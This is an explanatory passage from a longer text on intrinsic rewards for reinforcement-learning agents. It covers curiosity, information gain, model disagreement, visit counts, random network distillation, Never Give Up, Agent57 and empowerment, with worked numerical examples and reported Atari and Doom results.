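The double bars with the small 2 mean that the program squares the error in each feature and adds up the squares, and η sets the scale of the reward. Suppose there are only two features, and the program predicts (0.2, 0.9) but the result is (0.5, 0.5). The sum is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If η is 1, the agent receives half the sum, or 0.125.

The inverse model also keeps the encoder from giving every image the same features. If the features were all the same, the forward model would always be right and the curiosity reward would be zero. But the inverse model could not predict the agent's action from such features, so its training pushes the encoder away from them.

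The car with another driver matters to the agent, but its movements may reveal nothing about which action the agent just took, so the encoder may ignore it along with the leaves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible weakness of features learned this way.

### Curiosity in Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, on a map of nine rooms. The game gave the agent a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without curiosity and one that was rewarded for errors in predicting pixels.

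When attempts began at random points across the map, some close to the vest, the agent without curiosity could learn the task, but the curious agent learned it much faster. When every attempt began in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, the agent without curiosity failed, and both curious versions succeeded. From 350 steps away, only the agent with learned features found the vest. It achieved a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, presumably two out of three, since the researchers ran each method three times.

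To check whether any extra reward would have worked as well, they also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers. None of the agents trained this way reached the vest, even from 270 steps away. In another test, they covered 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with learned features still got a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent did much worse than it had without the noise.

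The researchers then removed the outside reward. An agent trained only on curiosity got more than 30 per cent of the way through the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It learned to dodge and kill enemies, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. It could not get past a pit 38 per cent of the way through, because jumping over it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

The pit poses the same problem as the 20-step task. Curiosity rewards the agent for reaching each new stretch of ground before the pit, but a nearly correct jump ends in the same familiar fall as a completely wrong one. A curiosity drive can guide the agent between extrinsic rewards only where there is something new to see along the way.

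Some of what the Mario agent learned was useful on other levels. On the second level, which looks different because it takes place at night, the trained agent did badly at first. After further curiosity training there, it travelled an average distance of 466, compared with 400 for an agent that had trained for the same time on that level alone. On the third level, it travelled 319 without any further training, but only 98 after more curiosity training. It had reached an obstacle it could not pass and could already predict everything up to that point, so it earned almost no curiosity reward. With no other reward to maintain its skills, its policy gradually got worse, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

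### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues ran a much larger test of what an agent learns from curiosity alone. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated-physics tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers recorded only to measure how well the agents played.

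The researchers also removed the end-of-game signal, a less obvious source of guidance. A learning program usually receives this signal and counts no reward after it, so an agent whose rewards are all positive benefits from staying alive, whatever the rewards are for. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for a high score. Without the signal, the agent keeps counting rewards after it dies and the next game begins, so death matters only because it changes what the agent sees next.

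Scores rose in most of the Atari games anyway. Agents with features from an inverse model scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the games. Agents with features from a random network that was never trained did so in 70 per cent. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives about 71 and 67 per cent for most of the training period.) Random play is a low standard, but in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score.

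In *Breakout*, an agent rewarded for prediction errors has a reason to avoid losing. Each brick the ball removes leaves a more irregular wall, which makes the ball's path harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent therefore earns more reward by continuing to hit the ball, which also scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest a more general reason why seeking prediction errors can lead an agent to play well. Game designers lead players through a series of new scenes and challenges, so in many games making progress largely means seeing new things.

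Both explanations depend on how people build games. If a game restarted in a different, unfamiliar place each time, dying would be a good way for a curious agent to earn reward. Curious agents could do worse than random ones in some of the Atari games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, where novelty and score did not go together or the agent explored poorly.

In *Pong*, the agent learned to play skilfully without trying to win. As training went on, games became longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play. In the two-player version, with curiosity-driven play on both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's software. The screen flashed random colours and the paddles stopped responding. The agent had learned to play *Pong* as a cooperative game, which someone who looked only at the length of the rallies could miss.

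More computing helped a curious agent get further in *Super Mario Bros.* With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Limited training was therefore part of what stopped the 2017 agent, as Pathak and colleagues had suspected.

Comparing ways of encoding the image produced a surprise. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, but features from the untrained random network did almost as well as those from the inverse model. Atari games may be simple enough to look at that any compact, unchanging summary will do, in which case the 2017 module's filter contributed little there. The learned features did transfer better from a daytime Mario level to a night-time one. (Burda later used a fixed random network to measure novelty directly, in a method called random network distillation.)

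### The noisy television

The problem Schmidhuber described in 1991 had not appeared in these games, so the researchers built an environment to produce it. They started from a well-known thought experiment in which a curious agent comes across a television showing random images. Even with a perfect model of the world, the agent cannot predict the next image. Its average reward then equals the entropy, or unpredictability, of what comes next, so the agent will look for the most unpredictable thing it can find.

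Burda and colleagues used a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. An agent trained only on that reward never found it, while an agent that also had curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-model features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after a long time.

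Learned features filter out noise that is unrelated to the agent's actions, but not noise that the agent causes. The white noise in *Doom* did not distract the agent because it changed whatever the agent did, so the inverse model could infer the agent's actions without it. When the agent has a remote control, a sudden change of picture is the best clue that it pressed the button. The inverse model therefore needs features that respond to the television, and the forward model then has to predict features of a random channel.

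An agent can get stuck even when the world is not random. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, describe a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys follow the laws of physics, but predicting how every key will move is so hard that the robot's errors might stay high for as long as it played, and it might never try another object.

### Rewarding a change in belief

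A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to different theories of how its world works, has a more exact way to separate ignorance from randomness. It can reward an observation according to how much the observation changes those probabilities, which is called information gain. If θ stands for a theory of the world, ξ for the agent's history so far, and a and s′ for its action and the resulting observation, the reward is

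r_int = D_KL[ p(θ | ξ, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | ξ) ]

where p(θ | ξ) is the agent's belief before the observation and p(θ | ξ, a, s′) its belief afterwards. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new belief is from the old one. For a list of separate theories, it is the sum of p_new × log₂(p_new / p_old), in bits.

Suppose the agent has found a lever and thinks it equally likely that the lever always opens a door or never does. It pulls the lever and the door opens. The agent's probability that the lever always works rises from 0.5 to 1, so the information gain is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. A second pull earns no reward because the agent is already certain. If the agent already knows that a television picks its channels at random, seeing a new channel doesn't change that belief, so the agent gets no reward for watching, however large the prediction error.

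The calculation is easy with two theories about a lever. When the world model is a neural network, however, each possible setting of its weights is a theory, and computing the new belief exactly would mean adding up over all of them. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, use an approximation. They store a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a spread, and treat the weights as independent. After each step, the program works out how the observation would shift and narrow these curves, and the agent receives

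r′ = r_ext + η D_KL[ q_new ‖ q_old ]

where q_old and q_new are the sets of curves before and after the shift, and η sets how strongly the agent explores.

Houthooft and colleagues' tests included tasks in which a car must climb out of a valley, a robot must swing a pole upright and a simulated cheetah must run five units forward. The agent received a reward of 1 only when it succeeded. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal in these tasks, while agents with VIME did significantly better. Houthooft and colleagues also connect information gain to Schmidhuber's later idea of rewarding an agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has seen. If the approximation were exact, that reward would be the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. In their experiments, the choice between the two rewards made no significant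 difference.

The main difficulty is scale. The cheetah's state can be described with 20 numbers, whereas a camera image has thousands, and the approximation becomes harder to maintain as the network grows. On the *Doom* task that starts 270 steps from the vest, Pathak and colleagues report an average score of 46 per cent for VIME and 100 per cent for their own module. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different learning algorithms and the VIME figure came from another research group. The algorithm used with VIME scored 26 per cent without curiosity, so VIME did help.

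The theories the agent considers also limit how well information gain works. If none of them allows for random channels, each new picture may shift the agent's beliefs from one wrong theory to another, and the agent will keep receiving reward for watching the television.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to estimate ignorance in 2019. They train five forward models instead of one, starting each from different random weights and giving each a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

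r_int = (1/k) Σ_i ‖ f_i(s, a) − f̄(s, a) ‖²

Here k is the number of models, f_i(s, a) is the prediction of model i, and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction. The models tend to disagree where the agent has little experience, because they have had little common data to learn from. They agree once they have all learned from enough examples.

The models should also come to agree on a random screen, because a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average. For the screen that shows 0 or 1, each model's prediction approaches 0.5. The variance of an estimate based on n observations is about 0.25/n, or 0.0025 after a hundred, while the squared error in predicting the next image stays at 0.25. The agent's reward for watching the screen therefore shrinks, even though it never learns to predict the next image.

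In ordinary Atari games, which contain little randomness, disagreement did as well as prediction error or slightly better in most cases. It also reportedly did not get stuck in environments with random behaviour, including noisier versions of Atari games.

An agent can also calculate disagreement before it acts, because the formula does not contain the next state, s′, whereas it can calculate prediction error only after seeing the result of its action. Pathak and colleagues used this advantage to train a real robot arm to interact with objects, adjusting the policy directly by calculating how a small change in the action would change the disagreement.

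*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) extends the idea to longer plans. Its agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model and uses it to simulate sequences of actions, while a group of small models predicts the features of each next observation. The agent can learn to head for distant places where these predictions differ, whereas an agent rewarded for past errors tends to return to places where its predictions have already failed. Because the additional models are small and predict only one step ahead, they add little computation.

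Disagreement is still only an estimate of ignorance. Five models of the same design can all make the same wrong prediction, so the agent gets no reward even though it has something to learn. When noise comes in many forms, the agent can also be rewarded where there is nothing to learn. The 0.25/n calculation assumes that the agent keeps returning to the same screen, but in a building with thousands of different screens, n may stay small for each one, and the models' predictions may continue to differ for a long time.

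More elaborate measures do not always perform better in practice. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 drives. Plain prediction error did very well in a game of gathering and crafting, and disagreement was among the best rewards for controlling simulated bodies.

Even a perfect measure of how much an agent learns would not show which things are worth learning. Suppose the house has a corridor of ten thousand tiles, each with a different fixed pattern. The robot's models can learn these patterns, so every new tile brings learning progress, information gain and disagreement between the models. The robot could spend months on the tiles before opening the door at the end of the corridor.

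## Rewarding novelty

A designer can also reward the agent for visiting places it has rarely been, regardless of how much there is to learn there. The robot in the tiled corridor needs no world model for this. It can count its visits to each tile and earn the most reward on the tiles it has visited least.

### Counting visits

The usual formula is

r_int = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited situation s, including this visit, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the robot earns 1.0 on its first visit to a tile, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. Since N(s) can only grow, the bonus fades without anyone having to switch it off, and late in training the agent acts almost entirely on extrinsic reward.

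The square root comes from statistics. If the robot has pulled a lever N times and noted how often something good happened, the uncertainty in its estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimate is least certain. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) recount in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that Strehl and Littman built an algorithm on this bonus in 2008 and proved a limit on how far the agent would fall short of the best policy. A bonus of β/N shrinks faster, falling to 1% of its initial value by the hundredth visit. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks this fast can support such a guarantee, because the agent may stop exploring too soon.

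These proofs apply to worlds in which the same situations recur, but camera images rarely repeat. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each Atari screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still allows 8¹⁷⁶⁴ different images. Moving one enemy a few pixels to the left creates a new image. The visit count N(s) is therefore 1 for almost every image, and the agent gets the same bonus for standing still as for finding a new room. One remedy listed in Yu and colleagues' survey is hashing, which sorts images into bins and counts visits to each bin. This works only if each bin groups images that belong together.

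### Counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived the count from a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images it has been trained on so far. Their model gives each pixel a probability based on its neighbours above and to the left, then multiplies these probabilities together. A new image can still get a fairly high probability if its parts are familiar.

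The program looks up the probability ρ of the current image, trains the model on that image once, and looks up the new probability ρ′. If the model were keeping a plain tally, with N̂ sightings of this image out of n̂ in total, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.02 and one round of training raises it to 0.0297. The pseudo-count is 2, and with β at 1 the bonus is about 0.71. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196 and the bonus 0.07. A model whose probability barely changes after another round of training must already have trained on many similar images.

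They tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, kept walking up for another 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero on the first crossing and then grew steadily with the actual count, although the cars were in different places each time. By the end the chicken had been at the top 1,285 times and at the start about 140,000 times. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the actual counts, but the one for the start was correctly the larger.

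Pseudo-counts also connect novelty to information gain, the Bayesian reward for a change in belief. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of density models, the information gain from an image never exceeds 1/N̂ or 1/√N̂. An agent with the square-root bonus should therefore explore at least as much as one rewarded for information gain. In their tests on 60 Atari games, a reward close to information gain did as well as the square-root bonus up to 50 million frames but worse by 200 million.

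*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), a follow-up, points out that the theory requires the density model's rate of learning to fall over time. If the model kept changing noticeably with every image, the pseudo-count would stay low however often the agent came back.

### Fifteen rooms

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the main test of these bonuses. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open one of two doors. A standard deep Q-network, which runs Q-learning with a neural network, averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames.

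After 50 million frames, an agent with pseudo-counts had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without them. With pseudo-counts, the agent averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 at 100 million frames. One run consistently reached 6,600, the highest published score at the time.

Bellemare and colleagues combined the bonus with a change to Q-learning, which made it use the actual return from each game alongside its own predictions. Without this change, the agent still explored much more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. They also added the bonus to another learning algorithm, A3C. That agent averaged 142.5 points when the program treated every lost life as the end of a game, and 1,127 when it did not.

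The early scores near zero were only partly due to a failure to explore. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent pressing buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, and that later learning algorithms reached about 2,500 points without an exploration bonus. The fair baseline for a novelty reward on this game is therefore about 2,500 points.

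### Imitating a random network

Burda and colleagues replaced the density model with two neural networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x). The second, the predictor, trains on the images the agent sees and tries to produce the same list. Its error is the bonus:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are useful, though meaningless in themselves, because a neural network usually makes larger errors on images unlike the ones it has trained on. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit was smaller when the mixture contained more examples of that digit.

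The target's output depends only on the image already on the screen, whereas the next image depends partly on chance. Burda and colleagues also tested an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen. It kept stepping back and forth between two rooms, a version of the noisy-television trap, because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random and the agent could never predict which room it would end up in. It averaged 400 points.

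They also kept separate value functions for the two kinds of reward. The agent's estimate of future novelty continues past the end of a game, as in the earlier curiosity tests, so that the agent does not avoid every risky jump towards an unexplored room. Its estimate of future points stops at the end of a game. Otherwise the agent could pick up an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever. The program adds the two estimates to choose actions.

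With the bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human player. One run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500. Agents that never received the game score consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. They picked up keys and opened doors because this led to new rooms, but they had no incentive to continue once these actions became repetitive, so their scores were erratic.

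### Novelty within a game and over a lifetime

Both of these bonuses fade permanently. Once a place has lost its novelty, the agent has no incentive to return, even if there is an unopened door on the far side. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by adding a second measure of novelty that resets with every game.

Their program begins each game with an empty memory. At every step it turns the screen into a list of features, compares them with the most similar entries in the memory, and then stores them. The sum of the similarities works as a visit count for this game alone, and the episodic reward, r_ep, is roughly one divided by its square root. The program then multiplies this by a measure of lifetime novelty, α:

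r_int = r_ep × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The measure α comes from random network distillation. It is 1 when the predictor's error is average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that. The agent receives r_ep multiplied by α, with the multiplier limited to between 1 and 5. If r_ep is 0.5, the agent receives 0.5 in a familiar room, 1.5 where α is 3, and at most 2.5. Because the multiplier never goes below 1, even a room the agent has entered ten thousand times brings some reward on the first visit in each game.

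The features come from an inverse model, like the one in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, so they mostly represent what the agent can influence. To test whether this mattered, Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. An agent with untrained features learned to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the game, but it had no need to explore further, because moving back and forth between two squares produced a new image every time. An agent with learned features followed each branch of the maze as far as it could, then turned back and tried the next.

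Because the novelty reward never fades, it keeps influencing the policy. The agent therefore learns 32 policies at once in a single network, each giving a different weight to novelty. One gives novelty no weight, and the researchers used that policy to measure the score.

The next table gives mean scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* from these three papers. PPO and R2D2 are learning algorithms with no intrinsic reward of their own, and Never Give Up is built on the version of R2D2 in the table.

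| Agent | Novelty reward | Training frames | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | Pseudo-counts | 100 million | 3,439 |
| PPO | None | About 2 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO | Random network distillation | About 2 billion | 8,152 |
| R2D2 | None | 35 billion | 2,300 |
| R2D2 | Random network distillation | 35 billion | 10,400 |
| Never Give Up | Episodic × lifetime | 35 billion | 10,400 |

Training amounts differ so much that only rows with the same algorithm and number of frames can be compared fairly. On that basis, lifetime novelty makes a large difference on this game, and the episodic part adds nothing. The opposite is true on *Pitfall!*, where R2D2 with random network distillation scored about zero, Never Give Up averaged 8,400, and a simpler version with only the episodic reward averaged 15,200. Badia and colleagues suggest that the rooms in *Pitfall!* look too much alike for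 lifetime novelty to help much. They chose some of the agent's settings by testing on these two games, so its scores there are probably slightly inflated.

### Scores across the Atari games

A bonus that helps on *Montezuma's Revenge* might not affect scores in other games, or might lower them. Bellemare and colleagues published final scores for A3C with and without a pseudo-count bonus on 58 games. The agent with the bonus did better on 30 and worse on 27, with one tie. It scored 5,476 in *Kangaroo*, compared with 47 without the bonus, and 8,706 in *Up and Down*, compared with 34,363 without it. The bonus did reduce the number of games in which the agent learned almost nothing, from 15 to 10.

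Random network distillation had mixed results even on games that researchers consider hard to explore. Burda and colleagues tested it on six of these games. The bonus clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Venture* and *Private Eye*, though the agent's 8,666 points in *Private Eye* were far below the human average of 69,571. It made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and in *Pitfall!* the agent never found a positive reward with or without it.

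In games where points come often, rewarding novelty can lower scores. Never Give Up scored 68,700 in *Beam Rider*, compared with 188,200 for the original R2D2, and 533 in *Breakout*, compared with 838. A version with a single policy for both novelty and points lost badly at *Pong*.

The best-known attempt to do well on every Atari game is Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which builds on Never Give Up. It uses separate value networks for intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and learns from longer stretches of play. Before each episode, a controller chooses one of 32 policies according to how many points each has earned recently, so the agent explores less in games that need little exploration. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. *Montezuma's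 Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye* took longer, and *Skiing* took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second.

Intrinsic reward seems to have mattered most to Agent57 in a few games with very sparse rewards. When the researchers ran R2D2 with the same kind of controller but no intrinsic reward, it exceeded the human benchmark on 54 games. Its median score was also higher than Agent57's, at about 2,358 per cent of the gap between random and human play, compared with 1,933 per cent. *Skiing*, the last game in which Agent57 passed the benchmark, was hard because the player receives the penalties for missed gates only at the end, so the agent needed a discount factor close to 1.

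Much of Agent57's performance also came from the large amount of experience it was trained on. In *Alien* it scored about 3,100 points after 1 billion frames and 252,900 after 90 billion, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). MEME, a later agent, scored about 41,000 after only 200 million frames.

Go-Explore, a method that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues published in 2019, returns the agent to saved states instead of relying on an intrinsic reward. The agent therefore does not have to survive the same traps again each time it explores beyond them. Badia and colleagues group Go-Explore with methods that sidestep the exploration problem with hand-made features, knowledge of the game or other special help. A simulator can restore an earlier state exactly, but a house robot would have to find its own way back.

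### When nothing is new

A novelty bonus fades, which suits a designer who only wants the task done, as long as the agent has found the extrinsic reward by then. Otherwise, the agent goes back to acting more or less at random. Burda and colleagues describe the bonuses as stepping stones that the policy has to use before they disappear.

In random network distillation the bonus can also vanish too early. Burda and colleagues considered the objection that the predictor might learn to copy the target network on every possible image, including ones the agent has never seen, and their test with handwritten digits suggested that ordinary training does not do this. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the disappearance of the signal over time as one of the method's two serious drawbacks, and attributes it to this kind of generalisation. (The other is that the random network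 needs a suitable starting point.)

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the target's fixed answer with samples from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus will shrink during training. The calculation assumes that the distributions for different situations are independent. This is not quite true when a neural network produces them, because similar images get similar distributions. Even if the assumption held, the bonus would still fade, though in a more orderly way.

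The episodic reward in Never Give Up does prevent it, and recent work supports the idea. In their 2026 comparison of 24 drives, Keller and colleagues let agents explore Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, for 5 million steps without using the game's rewards to direct them, then gave each agent 500,000 steps to practise the game itself. The agent that had explored with the Never Give Up reward did best, scoring 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps of practice to catch up, roughly six times as many, though this comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. Across nine settings, adding episodic novelty to random network distillation raised the average gain from 20.1 to 23.8 per cent, so most of the benefit came from random network distillation.

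### Which new things matter

Resetting the count does not help an agent distinguish an important novelty, such as the door at the end of the tiled corridor, from another patterned tile.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They think this may be because such moments are hard to reach and easy to die in, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a novelty bonus.

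The agent's use of keys in the same game shows a more serious limitation. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed. Opening an easy door earns points immediately, and the novelty bonus for saving the key is too small to make up for the lost points. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus is enough for short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that coordinate many decisions over a long period.

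One proposal is to get the ranking from a language model. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) used a small grid world in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The agent received a novelty bonus at each step, plus a second bonus based on a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how much the new situation would help. The prompt included the agent's mission and a list of the objects in view.

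Quadros and colleagues report that combining a novelty reward with a language model's ratings significantly improved performance, but they ran each version only three times and the individual runs do not clearly support this. With the novelty reward alone, one agent reached average rewards of about 0.7, one reached between 0.2 and 0.4, and one learned nothing. With the ratings added, two agents reached between 0.3 and 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. The ratings may have made complete failure less likely, but three runs are too few to tell.

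The language model rates each situation by how much it helps with the stated mission. Its rating is therefore closer to an extrinsic reward for partial progress, although Quadros and colleagues call both bonuses intrinsic. The model fills the role of a designer who knows which steps lead to the goal.

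## Rewarding control, and agents that set their own goals

The robot can only drive over the tiles in the corridor, whatever their pattern, but it can open the door at the end and reach new places. A reward for control over its surroundings would therefore favour the door.

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a reward called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. They wanted one measure that would work for any body in any environment. One of their examples is the board game Othello, in which a player with more available moves is usually better off. Money and social status similarly give people more options, which is one reason control-seeking machines also raise questions about power.

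### Counting options in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as messages and its later observations as what arrives at the other end of the line. The capacity of a communication channel is the most information it can carry, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations:

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's current situation, A is its action and S′ is the next situation. The mutual information, I, is the average number of bits of information that the next situation provides about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, p(a|s), so the formula uses the frequencies that maximize it.

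Mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Entropy, H, measures unpredictability, and N equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ N bits. The first term is large when many different outcomes could follow. The second is the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. An agent therefore has high empowerment when its actions can reliably produce many different outcomes.

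Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In the open, the four moves lead to four different cells. If the robot chooses them equally often, the first term is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the second is zero because each move has only one possible result. Its empowerment is 2 bits.

In a corner, two of the four moves run into walls and leave the robot in place, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To reach that maximum, the robot has to try each blocked move half as often as each open one. Choosing all four moves equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because the robot would stay put half the time. Beside a single wall, the robot still has 2 bits, since staying put counts as a fourth outcome.

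If the floor is so slippery that every move sends the robot to a random neighbouring cell, both terms are 2 bits, so its empowerment is zero. For the same reason, a television that changes channel by itself adds no empowerment. A button that selects a random channel adds at most 1 bit, for the choice between pressing it and not pressing it. Empowerment therefore avoids most of the noisy-television problem that affected curious agents.

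### Looking several steps ahead

To measure control over a longer period, Klyubin and colleagues replace the single action with a sequence of n actions and look at the observation at the end. In one example from a second 2005 paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, an agent on an infinite grid can move to any of the four adjacent cells or stay put. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts.

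They then added a box. When the box was fixed in place, it blocked some routes, and empowerment near it fell as low as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box, the same formula gave values as high as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could now control the box's final position as well as its own. But if the agent's sensors did not register the pushable box, the value went back to 5.93 everywhere, because empowerment counts only effects the agent can observe.

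Useless effects also add to empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues note that if eyes take resources to maintain, evolution guided by empowerment would remove them from an animal that lives in total darkness. If the animal could produce a flash of light, evolution would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash were useless.

Measuring control only one step ahead can miss it entirely. Anatoly Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that works like a lamp with two switches. A robot sets one switch and then the other, and the lamp comes on at the end only if the two settings differ. The first switch has no immediate effect, so it gives the robot no control at that step. If the robot set it at random and doesn't remember how, the second switch gives no control either, because each setting lights the lamp half the time. Over both steps together, the robot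 controls the lamp completely, which amounts to 1 bit of control.

But the number of sequences grows quickly. Four moves over ten steps give more than a million sequences, and if the world is partly random, each may have many results. Researchers therefore usually approximate channel capacity, which *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls "notoriously expensive to compute".

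### Estimating control from its results

One approximation uses an inverse model, like the one in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, but makes the quality of its guess about the action part of the reward:

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

q(a | s, s′) is the probability the inverse model gives to the action the agent took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave it beforehand. The reward is high when an action was hard to predict in advance but is easy to identify from its result.

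In the open part of the grid, a robot that chooses each of its four moves equally often has π = 1/4. A well-trained inverse model can identify every move from the robot's new position, so q = 1 and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼, or 2 bits. In the corner, an open move also earns 2 bits, but a blocked move earns only 1 because hitting either wall leaves the robot in the same position, so q = 1/2. The average is 1.5 bits, the same as before.

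An inverse model is usually easier to train than a forward model, which predicts the result of an action. The inverse model only has to choose among the actions that could have caused a known change, while the forward model has to cover every situation that might come next. That is difficult when the situations are camera images.

The average reward is a lower bound on empowerment, and it can fall short for two reasons. First, the inverse model may be poor. If it gives the move the robot made a probability of only 1/2 in the open, the robot gets 1 bit instead of 2. Second, the policy may use only some of the available moves. A robot that always goes left has π = 1 and gets no reward, even where it could move in any direction.

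This second shortfall can change what the agent learns. Empowerment measures what an agent could do, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls it a measure of possibility. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, notes that the action frequencies that achieve the capacity differ from those an empowerment-driven agent uses when it acts. An agent that could calculate the capacity of every position would walk straight to the one with the highest capacity. With the inverse-model reward, however, a robot that walks straight to the door earns nothing on the way, because its policy makes every step predictable, and it may earn more by moving randomly where it is.

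When motors can move by any amount, the agent can keep raising its reward by moving more violently, because larger movements are easier to tell apart. In a simulation without noise, the number of distinguishable movements can be infinite, which makes the empowerment infinite too. The designer therefore has to limit the range of movement and add noise.

### Settling for a toy

Empowerment does not fade with repetition as curiosity and lifetime novelty do. A light switch, for example, gives as much control on the thousandth press as on the first. Empowerment can therefore serve as a lasting drive, but the agent may never have a reason to leave a position that gives it a lot of control.

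Belikov points out that such an agent could stay in a fairly small area with many states it can switch between. Every open cell of the grid is worth 2 bits, so a robot rewarded for one-step empowerment has no incentive to look into the next room. The reward depends on the variety of outcomes available from the current state, H(S′ | s), while exploring the house requires variety across all the states the robot visits, H(S′). H(S′ | s) can be high while H(S′) stays fairly low.

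A controllable object makes this worse. A remote control with a button for each of 100 channels gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of empowerment, more than three times as much as the open floor. Writing ten random digits in a notebook gives about 33 bits if the robot can read them afterwards. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. Klyubin and colleagues saw the high empowerment around their pushable box as a sign that empowerment can be used to find interesting places, but an agent that maximised empowerment would have a reason to stay beside the box.

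Two agents can also earn a high reward for control from an exchange that accomplishes nothing. Suppose one sends a random letter of the alphabet and the other always repeats it. The sender has complete control over the reply, which earns it a reward of log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. The two can take turns as sender so that both earn this reward.

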